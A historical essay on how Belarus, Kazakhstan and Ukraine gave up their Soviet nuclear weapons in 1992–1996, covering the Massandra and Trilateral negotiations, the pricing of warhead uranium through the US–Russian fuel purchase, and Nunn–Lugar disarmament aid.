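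Belarus asked for neither money nor security guarantees before it voted. Its defence minister, Pavel Kazlousky, thought it should have bargained with the West, but he had little support. A few days after the vote, the foreign minister said that Belarus did not claim to own the uranium in the warheads but planned to discuss compensation for it with Russia. When Shushkevich delivered the NPT papers in Washington that July, the United States promised $59 million in disarmament aid. James Goodby, who negotiated the aid agreements, compared the process to "kicking open an open door".

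Most of those in Belarus who wanted the missiles to stay were attached to Moscow. A few old-guard deputies saw the weapons as a remnant of Soviet unity and a source of Russian protection. Alyaksandr Lukashenka, elected president in 1994, halted the withdrawal for similar reasons in July 1995, when 18 missiles were left. He expected the two countries to unite soon, so he saw no point in moving the missiles. The withdrawal resumed only after a visit by the Russian defence minister and a further delay.

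Kazakhstan bargained harder, though briefly. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the Soviet Union had carried out its first test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in 1949. Nazarbaev and his foreign ministry argued in early 1992 that this made the country a nuclear state, if only a temporary one. On 16 April Baker told him by telephone that the treaty had no such category. Nazarbaev then asked Baker to remove the NPT article from the draft protocol, arguing that it concerned a different treaty, but Washington's purpose in the protocol was to link the two treaties.

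Nazarbayev also wanted an American promise of immediate help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan. He didn't get it, but on 15 May he signed a collective security treaty with Russia and other former Soviet republics in Tashkent. The next day he wrote to Bush that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He still proposed that Russian missiles could stay in Kazakhstan under Russian control, just as American weapons stayed in allied countries under American control. The NPT would have permitted this, but the Bush administration wanted every weapon out while it had the chance.

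Nazarbaev signed his letter in Washington on 19 May. During the same visit he was pursuing an agreement with the American oil company Chevron, which was considering investing $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz oil field. He had little to bargain with, because most officers in the missile forces were Slavs whose loyalty he could not count on, and the missiles were aimed at the United States, whose investment he wanted. United Nations membership and Western recognition also mattered to Kazakhstan, which had been the last Soviet republic to declare independence.

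Kazakhstan's parliament was the first of the five legislatures to approve START I, but it did not vote on the NPT for another 17 months, partly because Ukraine was also delaying. Budjeryn explains that Kazakhstan's government was watching Ukraine and wanted the same concessions Kyiv won.

### What Ukraine meant by ownership

Before independence, Ukrainian nationalists were the strongest supporters of disarmament. A leader of Rukh, the main opposition movement, proposed the non-nuclear clause in the sovereignty declaration of July 1990. One reason was Chernobyl, and another was that nuclear forces would tie Ukraine to Moscow's command system. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft the declaration, said that "by being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence".

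After August 1991, much of Rukh changed its position. Ukraine was now a state, quarrelling with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and it did not want to concede that Russia was the only heir to the Soviet arsenal. In September 1992 Yuri Kostenko, a Rukh leader, environment minister and head of the Rada's working group on START I, listed four conditions for ratifying the treaty: other governments had to recognise Ukraine's ownership of the weapons, the United States had to pay for disarmament, Ukraine had to get back the uranium and plutonium from the warheads, and the nuclear powers had to guarantee Ukraine's security.

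In December the foreign ministry sent foreign embassies a more cautious version. The ministry claimed that Ukraine owned "all components" of the warheads, but said Ukraine had not tried to gain control of nuclear explosive devices. The NPT forbids non-nuclear states to gain such control. Dubinin saw the ministry's wording as an evasion, since all the components together make up a weapon, but it was also an attempt to put Ukraine's odd position into legal terms.

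Ukrainian politicians drew different conclusions from the claim. Kravchuk wanted recognition as Russia's equal and fair payment for what Ukraine was surrendering. Kostenko and Dmytro Pavlychko, a poet who chaired the Rada's foreign affairs committee, wanted to keep some missiles until the country found another way to protect itself. They had in mind the 46 SS-24s, which a Ukrainian factory had built. Kuchma, then prime minister and a former head of that factory, agreed with them.

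Hardly anyone argued for keeping nuclear weapons permanently. The exception was Volodymyr Tolubko, a deputy and former missile commander, who proposed in July 1993 that the SS-24s serve as a deterrent against the United States. He admitted that this would work only in cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would demand a military union in return, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

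Budjeryn thinks American policy made the weapons seem more valuable to Ukrainians. Western delegations came to Kyiv during an economic collapse and asked first about warheads. Some Ukrainians concluded that the West was interested in Ukraine only because of the warheads, and that Ukraine should give them up slowly.

### The talks of 1993

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met in Moscow on 15 January 1993 and told their governments to negotiate the removal of the strategic weapons. Yeltsin was willing to state Russia's security guarantees in advance, but they would take effect only after Ukraine had joined both START I and the NPT. American officials said a week later that Ukraine had turned down the guarantees on offer. Ukraine also wanted Russia to promise not to use economic pressure against it or cut off energy supplies.

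The delegations first met on 26 January at Irpin, near Kyiv. Dubinin offered to take all the strategic warheads to Russia and to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return. The fuel would be worth as much as the material in the warheads, minus Russia's costs. Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian side, replied that Ukraine owned the warheads and had not decided where they would be dismantled. Dubinin said Russia could not accept Ukraine's claim of ownership because the NPT barred Russia from helping another state acquire nuclear weapons.

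He also tried to get a plain answer on whether Ukraine would give up everything. He read Kravchuk's letter to Bush aloud to Ivan Bizhan, the deputy defence minister, and asked him to confirm that it still held. Bizhan avoided the question, then promised a written reply by the next morning, but it had not arrived by then. When the military experts met again in Moscow a month later, the Ukrainians would not discuss the subject.

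Dubinin presents all this as stalling, and some of it probably was. But he also reports that the Ukrainian specialists feared miscalculating the compensation because the data they needed were in Moscow. Ukraine had already sent away its tactical warheads without agreeing on a price, so it had reason to take its time.

On 27 April, 162 Rada deputies declared that parliament must confirm Ukraine's ownership of the weapons before it discussed START I. Three days later, Yeltsin wrote to Kravchuk that he would discuss paying for the uranium in the strategic warheads, but only as a gesture of goodwill. He offered nothing for the tactical ones. Both governments were by then willing to discuss exchanging fuel for warheads, but they disagreed about whether Russia owed Ukraine the fuel.

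### Washington offers aid first

The Bush administration had dealt with Ukraine mainly as a nuclear problem. It had set aside $175 million in disarmament aid in the autumn of 1992, but wanted ratification before releasing the money. This gave the Rada little reason to hurry. The aid programme was slow everywhere. By late March 1993 Washington had formally committed only $31 million of its Nunn–Lugar money to all the former Soviet republics, and had spent very little of that.

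President Clinton's new administration reviewed the policy that spring and decided to offer aid and a broader relationship first. In June, Les Aspin, the defence secretary, and Strobe Talbott, the ambassador-at-large for the former Soviet states, went to Kyiv, where they proposed a charter of American-Ukrainian partnership and offered to mediate between Ukraine and Russia. The change made sense because the old approach depended on Ukraine trusting that rewards would follow. Under the new approach, the United States could also start paying for disarmament while the Rada was still arguing.

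Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to three-way talks at a summit in Tokyo in July, but Dubinin insists that the talks were barely needed. He went to Kyiv in August with Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, and in two days they settled everything except the timetable. The drafts said that Russia would dispose of all the warheads and compensate Ukraine with reactor fuel, and they no longer mentioned ownership. When Dubinin brought them to London, where the three-way talks were due to begin, he found Talbott oddly subdued. He suspects that Talbott was disappointed to have nothing to mediate. The agreement fell apart within weeks.

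### Massandra

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, on 3 September 1993. By Dubinin's account, they approved the drafts and agreed that all the strategic warheads would leave Ukraine within 24 months after it ratified START I. The two prime ministers signed a confidential protocol to this effect. Buteiko, an adviser to Kravchuk, then got hold of the papers and altered the protocol by hand. He crossed out "all" and inserted a phrase limiting the protocol to forces "falling under the treaty".

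Six days later, a Kyiv newspaper printed a photocopy of the protocol with the changes visible. Russia protested, the Ukrainians would not restore the original wording, and Russia annulled the protocol.

The dispute was about Ukraine's 46 SS-24 missiles, which carried 460 warheads. Some Ukrainian politicians maintained that START I did not cover these missiles, so under the altered text Ukraine could have kept them. Kravchuk had argued nearly the opposite in January 1992. He complained that the treaty provided for eliminating only 130 of the 176 weapons he had counted in Ukraine, and said he wanted to eliminate the other 46 too. He called the weapons warheads, but his figures were for missiles.

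In Budjeryn's account, by contrast, the Ukrainians discovered at the signing that the Russian-drafted protocol covered all the warheads, whereas they wanted it to cover only those subject to START I. The two accounts are compatible if Kravchuk had agreed to something his officials would not accept. Dubinin lends this some support, recalling that the Ukrainian defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, attacked his own president's agreement at the meeting. Either way, a bilateral agreement could not survive if the Ukrainian side was divided and each government suspected the other of manipulating the text.

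### The Rada's conditions

In mid-November Kravchuk asked the Rada to approve the whole package. He got fewer than 170 votes, over 50 short of the number he needed. On 18 November the deputies ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol, but with 13 conditions. They declared the weapons to be Ukrainian state property and rejected Article V of the protocol, which committed Ukraine to joining the NPT. They agreed to eliminate only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads.

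The Rada seems to have based these percentages on the average cut that START I required of the Soviet side. The treaty allowed 6,000 warheads, and the four republics had 10,309 according to the treaty declaration that De Andreis and Calogero reproduce, so the overall cut was 42 per cent. The launcher percentage was presumably calculated the same way. Ukraine would thus make a proportional cut as an equal successor of the Soviet Union, as the treaty would have required without the letters and the NPT. This would have left it with about 900 warheads by the START count.

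Russia and the United States refused to recognise the ratification. A state cannot accept a treaty while rejecting its central terms, and the US Senate had approved START I on the understanding that the letters were binding. Kravchuk called the refusal to join the NPT "a major political mistake", and later said that Ukraine had been on the brink of isolation and an economic blockade.

But the Rada also offered to lift its reservations if Ukraine received security guarantees and compensation. The vote alarmed Washington, which increased its diplomatic efforts, and within two months the three governments had an agreement. The resolution worked as a bargaining move, whether or not the deputies had intended it as one.

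### The Trilateral Statement

Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. In its opening passages, the three presidents said they would treat one another as equal partners, wording that mattered in Kyiv. Kravchuk then repeated Ukraine's Lisbon promises to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on its territory within the START I period and to join the NPT as soon as possible.

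The next clauses set out what Ukraine would receive for giving up the warheads. The presidents agreed that Russia would send reactor fuel to Ukraine while Ukraine sent warheads to Russia, so neither had to complete its part first. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles and silos. Russia, the United States and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once START I was in force and Ukraine had joined the NPT.

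An annex set out the first ten months. Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles, and would deactivate all 46 SS-24s by removing their warheads. The United States would advance Russia $60 million for its costs and deduct that sum from later purchases of Russian uranium. Ukraine would send the remaining warheads later.

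The annex dealt with the problem that had wrecked the Massandra agreement by letting each side see whether the other was delivering before it had given up much itself. The United States was also paying enough to have a reason to watch both sides. The annex put the disputed SS-24s at the front of the schedule, so Ukraine could no longer leave them for a later round of disarmament.

Budjeryn reports that, in a confidential part of the bargain, Russia also agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads, which Yeltsin had refused to do the previous April. Kyiv saw this as recognition that the warheads had been Ukrainian, although Russia never said so.

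Steven Pifer, who worked on the negotiations at the State Department, dates American engagement in the three-way talks from the apparent breakdown in September 1993 in *The Trilateral Process*. Aspin and Talbott had offered to mediate in June, but Dubinin's August drafts briefly made it look as if Russia and Ukraine could reach a deal on their own. In a 2009 lecture, reported in the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer called the outcome a "win-win-win solution" because it removed the weapons and answered Ukraine's main concerns. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* adds that Ukraine escaped the pariah status of North Korea and Iran.

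This verdict comes from a participant, but it is fair about what each side received in 1994. Ukraine got nearly everything on Kostenko's list in some form, though it received fuel in place of its uranium and assurances in place of guarantees. The exchange was less equal over time, because Ukraine could not get its warheads back if the other governments broke their promises.

### The votes of 1994

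In early February 1994 the Rada lifted its conditions on START I and withdrew its objection to Article V, but it did not approve the NPT itself. Parliamentary and presidential elections then delayed the NPT vote until the autumn. Ukraine and Russia did not have to wait for that vote to carry out the annex, and in May their prime ministers signed an agreement on the details. In July the new president, Kuchma, told Clinton by telephone that 307 strategic warheads had already gone to Russia, about 50 percent more than the annex required by November.

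Kuchma's support for joining the NPT was hard to predict. As prime minister he had wanted to keep the SS-24s, and on 2 August he visited the missile division at Pervomaisk and said he intended to keep them with conventional warheads. Budjeryn cannot tell whether he was trying to save the Ukrainian missile industry or gain leverage over Washington. But when the American arms control official Thomas Graham came to Kyiv in September to argue for the NPT, he found that the leadership had already decided to join.

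Kuchma told the Rada that producing nuclear weapons would cost $160 billion to $200 billion over ten years. He could also tell deputies that the nuclear powers would put their security assurances in a separate document. On 16 November the Rada approved accession to the NPT with only a few votes against, but the law still described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons. Under the law, Ukraine would also treat the use or threat of force by a nuclear state, or economic coercion, as "extraordinary circumstances" jeopardising its supreme interests. The phrase comes from the NPT's withdrawal clause, so the Rada was keeping legal grounds to leave the treaty.

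Moscow asked the next day whether Ukraine was joining the NPT as a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. The question was still unresolved on the eve of the Budapest summit, where the security assurances were ready for signature. The delegations negotiated through the night, and by morning the Ukrainians had written a diplomatic note confirming that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. Kuchma handed over the accession papers that day, 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force.

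### Why Ukraine agreed

Pressure is the simplest explanation, but only a partial one. The United States and Russia wanted the same thing, and Ukraine was poor and needed Western loans. Kravchuk's remark about a blockade shows that he took the danger seriously. In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign ministry warned the country's leaders that keeping the weapons would violate the non-proliferation regime, and it recommended giving them up. But Washington and Moscow pressed all three republics, so pressure cannot explain why they took such different paths. Almost two years of it also failed to prevent the Rada's vote of November 1993.

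Domestic politics explains the differences better. In Belarus, nationalists held about a tenth of the seats in parliament, and in Kazakhstan, Nazarbaev kept the nationalists out of power. In Ukraine, the opposition won about a quarter of the seats in 1990, and one of its leaders, Kostenko, ran both the Rada's review of START I and the negotiations with Russia. Fear of Russia therefore influenced policy far more in Ukraine than in the other two republics.

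Compensation mattered, though perhaps less than the sums suggest. Russia had offered reactor fuel for the strategic warheads in January 1993, and the August drafts included it, but the agreement still failed at Massandra. The Trilateral Statement added payment for the tactical warheads, an American contribution and a schedule that didn't depend on trusting Moscow. Ukraine also needed more financial help than payment for the uranium. It had hyperinflation, and it could stabilise its currency only with help from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had the most influence. Volodymyr Horbulin, Kuchma's national security adviser, later said the main benefit of disarmament was that it made cooperation with the West possible.

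The security assurances helped Kuchma win votes in parliament but probably did not persuade the government. Its diplomats had known since the end of 1992 that Washington would offer nothing beyond commitments it had already made elsewhere. Budjeryn finds that Ukraine's leaders knew the assurances were weak, and the withdrawal language in the accession law supports this. The leaders insisted on a separate document signed at the highest level because it was the most they could get.

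Ukraine's claim to own the weapons was partly a way of asking for money, but at least some deputies in the Rada also cared about recognition for its own sake. The Rada repeated the claim in November 1994, when compensation was already agreed and the claim put the Budapest ceremony at risk. The wish for recognition also favoured disarmament, because Ukrainian leaders wanted their country to be a respectable European state, and in the early 1990s a government that defied the NPT was likely to be classed with Iraq and North Korea. Budjeryn gives the treaty much of the credit, since without it Ukraine could have inherited nuclear weapons on the same terms as tanks.

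Ukraine lacked the launch codes and relied on Russia to maintain the warheads, so most Ukrainian leaders treated the weapons as something to exchange. American officials had suspected this since the halt in shipments of tactical weapons in March 1992, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency report that Budjeryn cites. The National Security Archive, which has published American, Russian and Ukrainian records of the negotiations, criticises later Ukrainian nostalgia for nuclear status because it leaves out the diplomatic, financial and environmental drawbacks of keeping the weapons.

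Ukraine's limited control over the weapons and the cost of overcoming those limits best explain why it gave them up. Both applied from the start, so they do not explain why it took until the end of 1994. The timing depended more on the Rada's distrust of Russia, its demand for payment and recognition, and Washington's decision in 1993 to stop waiting for ratification before offering anything.

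## How the uranium in the warheads was priced and paid for

Ukraine asked for payment for its warheads before anyone had agreed what they were worth. Nobody sold weapon-grade uranium on an open market, so it had no market price. The United States and Russia in effect gave it one in February 1993, when they agreed to turn it into reactor fuel, which power companies buy every year.

### The 1993 purchase agreement

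Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium over 20 years and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. The uranium was surplus from disarmament and military stockpiles, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). The deal was worth about $12 billion at the time, or $24,000 per kilogram of highly enriched uranium.

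The money gave Russia a reason to dismantle warheads that it might otherwise have left in its overfull depots. It also changed the argument over the warheads in Ukraine, because a politician in Kyiv who wanted compensation could now multiply the uranium's estimated weight by its price instead of picking a sum.

The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation, and the Russian seller, Tenex, signed the purchase contract in 1994. *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013) reported that 472.6 tonnes had been converted and delivered with less than a year to go. The last shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013 and reached Baltimore in December.

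By then the United States had spent $17 billion, according to Fox News' *US, Russia complete 'Megatons to Megawatts' program aimed at eliminating uranium* (2015), which took the figure from the American broadcaster NPR. That is about 40 per cent more than the original valuation, but the two sums are hard to compare exactly because the United States also transferred natural uranium to Russia under the deal.

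The US Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) estimates that the fuel met about a third of American reactors' need for enrichment over the two decades. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear analyst quoted in Discover's *Russia's Decommissioned Nuclear Bombs Provide 10% of U.S. Electricity*, called the program the only time in history "when disarmament was actually profitable". It was profitable for Russia, but Ukraine had to negotiate separately for a share.

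The Moscow Times' *Final Uranium Fuel From Russia Arrives in U.S.* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same quantity of uranium-235 as its threshold for one bomb, so the 20,000 was probably calculated from the tonnage, not counted from real warheads. Taking 25 kilograms of HEU per warhead as a rough guide, the uranium in each was worth about $600,000 at $24,000 a kilogram.

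### How much fuel a kilogram of weapon uranium makes

Diluting HEU means mixing it with uranium of much lower enrichment, called blendstock. Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the two ingredients must equal the amount in the fuel. This gives the formula:

LEU produced = HEU × (HEU enrichment − blendstock enrichment) / (LEU enrichment − blendstock enrichment)

One kilogram of HEU at 90 per cent, blended with blendstock at 1.5 per cent, makes about 30.5 kilograms of fuel at 4.4 per cent. The calculation is (90 − 1.5) / (4.4 − 1.5), or 88.5 / 2.9. Of that fuel, one kilogram came from the warhead and 29.5 kilograms were blendstock.

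The HEU contains 0.90 kilograms of uranium-235 and the blendstock about 0.44, for a total of 1.34 kilograms, or 4.4 per cent of the 30.5 kilograms of fuel. The blendstock therefore supplies about a third of the uranium-235 in the fuel. Russia had to produce the blendstock, which is one reason it wanted to deduct its costs before paying Ukraine.

The amount of fuel depends heavily on its enrichment. At 3 per cent, the same kilogram of HEU makes 59 kilograms of fuel, and at 5 per cent only about 25. At 4.4 per cent, the 500 tonnes of HEU in the purchase agreement would make roughly 15,000 tonnes of fuel. The 500 tonnes was the weight before dilution, though Discover gives it as the weight of the low-enriched uranium.

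### How Ukraine got a share

Dubinin had offered Ukraine reactor fuel for its strategic warheads in January 1993, a few weeks before the purchase agreement. The agreement gave Washington a way to press Moscow to honour such an offer. According to Pifer, American officials told the Russians that the purchase could not go ahead without an arrangement to compensate Ukraine fairly. Russia stood to earn $12 billion over 20 years, so it had good reason to settle Ukraine's much smaller claim.

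American officials tended to agree with Russia that Ukraine could not both own nuclear weapons and join the NPT, and they avoided the dispute over ownership where they could. But they firmly believed that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium in the warheads. The American position let Russia pay for the uranium without conceding that the weapons had ever been Ukrainian.

The Americans first suggested that Russia pay by cancelling some of Ukraine's debt for natural gas. The Russians disliked the idea and preferred to send fuel, though Pifer recalls little enthusiasm for that either. The deduction for Russia's costs, part of Dubinin's offer, covered diluting the uranium and making the fuel rods.

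Because Ukraine was paid in fuel, the two sides had to agree only on quantities of uranium and not on its price, apart from the deduction for costs. Neither side seems to have stressed this advantage. Ukraine's compensation also rose in value if uranium became more expensive. The fuel was nearly as useful as money to Ukraine, which depended on Russia to supply its nuclear power stations and would have had to buy the fuel anyway.

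Some of the warheads also contained plutonium, for which Ukraine received nothing. Pifer's explanation is that plutonium, unlike HEU, had no legal commercial value.

### The exchange and the American advance

The Trilateral Statement of January 1994 linked the exchange of warheads for fuel to the American purchase of Russian uranium. The arrangement was weak at the beginning because Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash and had to spend money almost at once to prepare and ship the fuel.

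The American advance of $60 million was meant to fill this gap. According to the annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), the money could go towards transporting and dismantling the warheads as well as making the fuel. The National Security Archive credits the Nunn–Lugar aid programme with helping to pay for the conversion of warhead material into fuel for Ukraine. But the $60 million was an early payment for uranium that the United States had already agreed to buy, so if Russia delivered, Washington lost only the temporary use of the money.

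The advance covered about three-quarters of the value of the HEU needed for the first instalment of fuel, the 100 tonnes due within ten months. Making that much fuel at 4.4 per cent enrichment takes about 3,280 kilograms of HEU, which would have been worth $79 million under the purchase agreement.

The first fuel rods are very unlikely to have contained uranium from Ukraine's own warheads. Warheads began moving under the schedule in March 1994, and by April Ukrainian officials reported that fuel was arriving. That left little time to dismantle a warhead, dilute its uranium and manufacture a fuel assembly, so Russia must have used uranium it already had. Uranium of a given enrichment is interchangeable, so Ukraine did not have to wait for the dismantling plants, which were already behind schedule.

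Under the annex, Russia and the United States would also promote an agreement placing all of Ukraine's nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, so that Russia could export the fuel without hindrance.

### What the first instalment implies about the warheads

Dividing the 3,280 kilograms of HEU by the 200 warheads that Ukraine owed in the same ten months gives about 16 kilograms per warhead. This is below the 25 kilograms implied by the figure of 20,000 warheads, but plausible.

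This figure is an estimate, because the annex does not give the enrichment of the fuel. It falls to about 8 kilograms if the fuel was at 3 per cent and rises to about 20 if it was at 5 per cent. Russia was also entitled to keep some of the value to cover its costs, so the warheads probably contained more uranium than the amount calculated from the fuel.

The number of warheads is uncertain too, because 200 was a minimum. De Andreis and Calogero report that by the autumn of 1994 Ukraine had sent 360 warheads in four trainloads and Russia had supplied the 100 tonnes of fuel. On those figures, the fuel represented only about 9 kilograms of HEU per warhead. Russia may have been behind with its payments, but the negotiators may instead have chosen round numbers to get both deliveries moving and left the exact balance for later.

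### Why the payments kept pace with the trains

Ukraine insisted on receiving fuel at the same rate as it gave up warheads. In early February 1994, Ukrainian and Russian officials agreed on monthly schedules for both. The Americans had expected to broker these details and were pleasantly surprised. Ukraine sent 60 warheads to Russia in March. It complained at first that fuel deliveries were slow to start, and each side later complained about minor delays by the other.

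Matching fuel deliveries to warhead shipments limited what either side could gain by cheating. A shipment of sixty warheads was about 3 per cent of the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, and at $600,000 each, their uranium was worth about $36 million. If Russia stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could hold back the next train and would have lost a month or two of payments. Ukraine did not need to trust Russia for the whole two and a half years, or find a court that could make Russia pay. Russia could likewise withhold fuel if the warheads stopped arriving.

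Ukraine had learned from its tactical weapons to agree on a price before handing weapons over. It had sent the tactical weapons away without one, and got compensation for them only by making that payment a condition of giving up the strategic warheads.

The protection weakened with each train that left, because Ukraine had fewer warheads left to withhold. After the last train, Ukraine would have to rely on Russian goodwill for anything still unpaid. In May 1996 the two governments fell out over the debt relief that Russia had promised for the tactical warheads, which Ukraine had sent away four years earlier. Ukraine was still using its strategic warheads as security for that payment, and the dispute threatened to stop the final shipments. The governments settled it in time for the last two trains to leave on 31 May.

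The method worked for fuel because fuel could be delivered in instalments, but it could not protect the security assurances given to Ukraine, which would matter most after the last warhead had left the country.

### Debt relief for the tactical warheads

Ukraine brought up the tactical warheads at the first three-way meeting, in London in August 1993, and Russia refused to provide fuel as compensation for them. Strobe Talbott then returned to the idea of cancelling debt, which the Russians had already rejected for the strategic warheads. Ukraine owed between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for Russian gas. Talbott told Georgiy Mamedov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, that Russia was unlikely to collect the money, given the state of Ukraine's economy, and might as well trade the debt for a settlement.

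By the January 1994 talks in Washington, Russia was willing to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons but would not say so in public. Every Soviet republic had once had such weapons on its territory, and Moscow feared that the others would also ask for compensation. The Ukrainian government was ready to send all its warheads by 1 June 1996 but did not want the Rada to know that it had accepted a date so much earlier than START I required.

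American officials proposed putting both promises in private letters between the presidents. Kravchuk's letter gave the date. Yeltsin's letter promised compensation for the tactical warheads and said the amount would be settled within four months. Clinton's letter acknowledged the other two. Neither the Trilateral Statement nor its annex mentions tactical weapons.

The two sides agreed on a figure in only a few weeks. Pifer puts it at $400 million to $520 million. This was between a fifth and a third of the gas debt.

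The value of the debt relief is debatable. Russia gave up money it might never have received. But the debt was a burden on Ukraine even if it could not pay, because Russia sometimes reduced gas deliveries over it. Cancelling part of the debt removed some of Russia's leverage, at least until Ukraine ran up new debts.

### What the three republics asked for

De Andreis and Calogero estimate Ukraine's compensation for its strategic warheads at $1 billion, most of it in fuel. The press reported the same figure when the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, but Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* described it as future profits from selling the uranium. Ukraine was to receive fuel for its own reactors, so the $1 billion is best understood as the value of that fuel rather than cash.

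The Trilateral Statement also recognised that Kazakhstan and Belarus should receive compensation, and the presidents declared that "fair and timely" arrangements existed for all three republics. The declaration was premature, because in 1994 neither Kazakhstan, which wanted $1 billion, nor Belarus, which wanted $50 million, had an agreement with Russia. It is unclear what the two finally received for the uranium in the warheads.

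The table divides each sum by the number of warheads. It assumes that Kazakhstan's claim covered only its strategic weapons.

| Warheads | Sum | Status in 1994 | Approximate number | Value per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, strategic | $1 billion | agreed, mostly in fuel | 1,900 | $530,000 |
| Ukraine, tactical | $400–520 million | agreed, as debt relief | 2,500 | $160,000–210,000 |
| Kazakhstan | $1 billion | claimed | 1,410 | $710,000 |
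| Belarus | $50 million | claimed | 81 | $620,000 |
| Russia's sale to the United States | $12 billion | contracted | 20,000 (by conversion) | $600,000 |

Belarus's claim was very close to the $600,000 yardstick, and its officials may have done the same multiplication. Kazakhstan asked for nearly a fifth more than the yardstick. Neither claim was extravagant as an opening bid, especially since Russia would have deducted its costs.

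Compensating Kazakhstan and Belarus was more complicated because Russia planned to keep some of their weapons in service. It would add the SS-25 missiles from Belarus to its own strategic forces, along with Kazakhstan's 40 bombers and their cruise missiles. Since it would not dismantle these weapons, it would have no uranium from them to sell. Russia could argue that it was earning nothing from the warheads, but the two republics could answer that it was getting working weapons, which were worth more to it than the metal inside. The Trilateral Statement did not settle this, since it referred to compensation for warheads going to Russia "for dismantling".

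Belarus and Kazakhstan also had less leverage than Ukraine. Both had already approved START I and joined the NPT, so they could no longer delay either treaty. By December 1994 Kazakhstan had sent away all its bombers and 12 of its 104 missiles, and Belarus had sent away 45 of its 81 missiles.

### Whether Ukraine was underpaid

Kravchuk's critics in Kyiv accused him of giving up too much for too little at Massandra in September 1993, and the complaint persisted after the Trilateral Statement. The purchase agreement offers little support for that complaint about the strategic warheads. If each of the 1,900 warheads contained 25 kilograms of HEU, the uranium was worth about $1.1 billion before costs. If each contained the 16 kilograms implied by the first instalment, it was worth about $750 million, which puts the estimate of $1 billion between the two figures.

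Ukraine was also due its fuel within about two and a half years, while Russia had to wait two decades for the United States to pay in full. Fuel worth a dollar in 1995 was more valuable than a dollar paid in 2013, particularly to a country in economic collapse.

The complaint is stronger for the tactical warheads. If 2,500 of them had contained 25 kilograms each, their uranium would have been worth $1.5 billion. Ukraine received about a third of that or less in debt relief. But tactical warheads come in many types, from artillery shells to aircraft bombs, and there is no evidence that they contained as much uranium as the strategic ones. The debt relief would have been a fair price if they contained an average of 7 to 9 kilograms each.

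A much higher Ukrainian estimate valued the uranium and plutonium at $2.8 billion. Each strategic warhead would have needed more than 60 kilograms of HEU for the HEU in those warheads alone to be worth that much. The estimate makes more sense if it included the tactical warheads or put a high value on the plutonium. Ukraine could fairly complain that Russia kept the plutonium without paying for it, but no lawful buyer would have paid Ukraine for it either.

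Russians could argue that Ukraine was overpaid. The whole Soviet Union had paid for the uranium, plants in Russia had enriched it, and by Russia's account Ukraine had never owned it. On this view, Ukraine profited because the army happened to have put missiles there. But the argument is weakened by Russia's failure to share its $12 billion with the other republics that had helped pay for the arsenal.

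The dispute is hard to settle because the amount of uranium in each type of warhead was a military secret. Ukraine could count the fuel assemblies it received, but it had to rely on Russia for the weight of the uranium it gave up in exchange.

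## Nunn–Lugar aid and the removal of the strategic warheads

The fuel exchange settled what Ukraine would receive for the uranium in its strategic warheads. But Ukraine could not afford on its own to take the warheads off their missiles, move them to Russia and destroy the empty silos. The United States helped through the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

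### The law of December 1991

President Bush signed the Nunn–Lugar programme into law on 12 December 1991, while the Soviet Union was breaking up, as part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. The act provided no new money. It let the president transfer up to $400 million from existing defence funds, but not from anything the defence secretary considered essential to the readiness of American forces, such as training.

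A republic could receive aid only if the president certified that it was committed to putting substantial resources of its own into destroying weapons, forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and keeping material from destroyed warheads out of new ones. It also had to be committed to helping the United States verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements, and respecting human rights, including the rights of minorities. The president had wide discretion because he had to certify only a commitment.

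Officials had to use American technology and technicians where feasible, tell Congress 15 days before committing any funds, and report every quarter. The president could make aid conditional on repayment in oil, minerals or industrial goods.

Congress raised the ceiling on the aid to $800 million in 1992. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the programme's aims expanded that year to include dismantling missiles and their launchers. In 1993 Congress required a separate certification for every year of aid. It also allowed spending on housing for officers who lost their posts, but only if dismantlement depended on it and no other money was available.

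### Why the aid arrived slowly

*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the programme, explains that the United States responded to specific requests from the recipient governments. Before the United States could act on a request, it and the recipient had to sign an umbrella agreement, which covered diplomatic immunity and exempted foreign contractors from taxes and customs duties. They then negotiated further agreements on particular kinds of work, of which there were 38 by mid-1995. The Pentagon could notify Congress, hire contractors and ship equipment only after these steps. Recipients got goods and services but no cash, which made the aid harder to steal but slower to deliver.

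Russia signed its umbrella agreement in June 1992 and Belarus in October. Ukraine did not sign until October 1993 and Kazakhstan until that December, when the programme was entering its third year. De Andreis and Calogero think the reluctance of Ukraine and Kazakhstan to join the NPT made it harder to build trust with donors. But the United States also caused some of the delay by making aid to Ukraine conditional on ratification of START I, a condition it dropped only in 1993.

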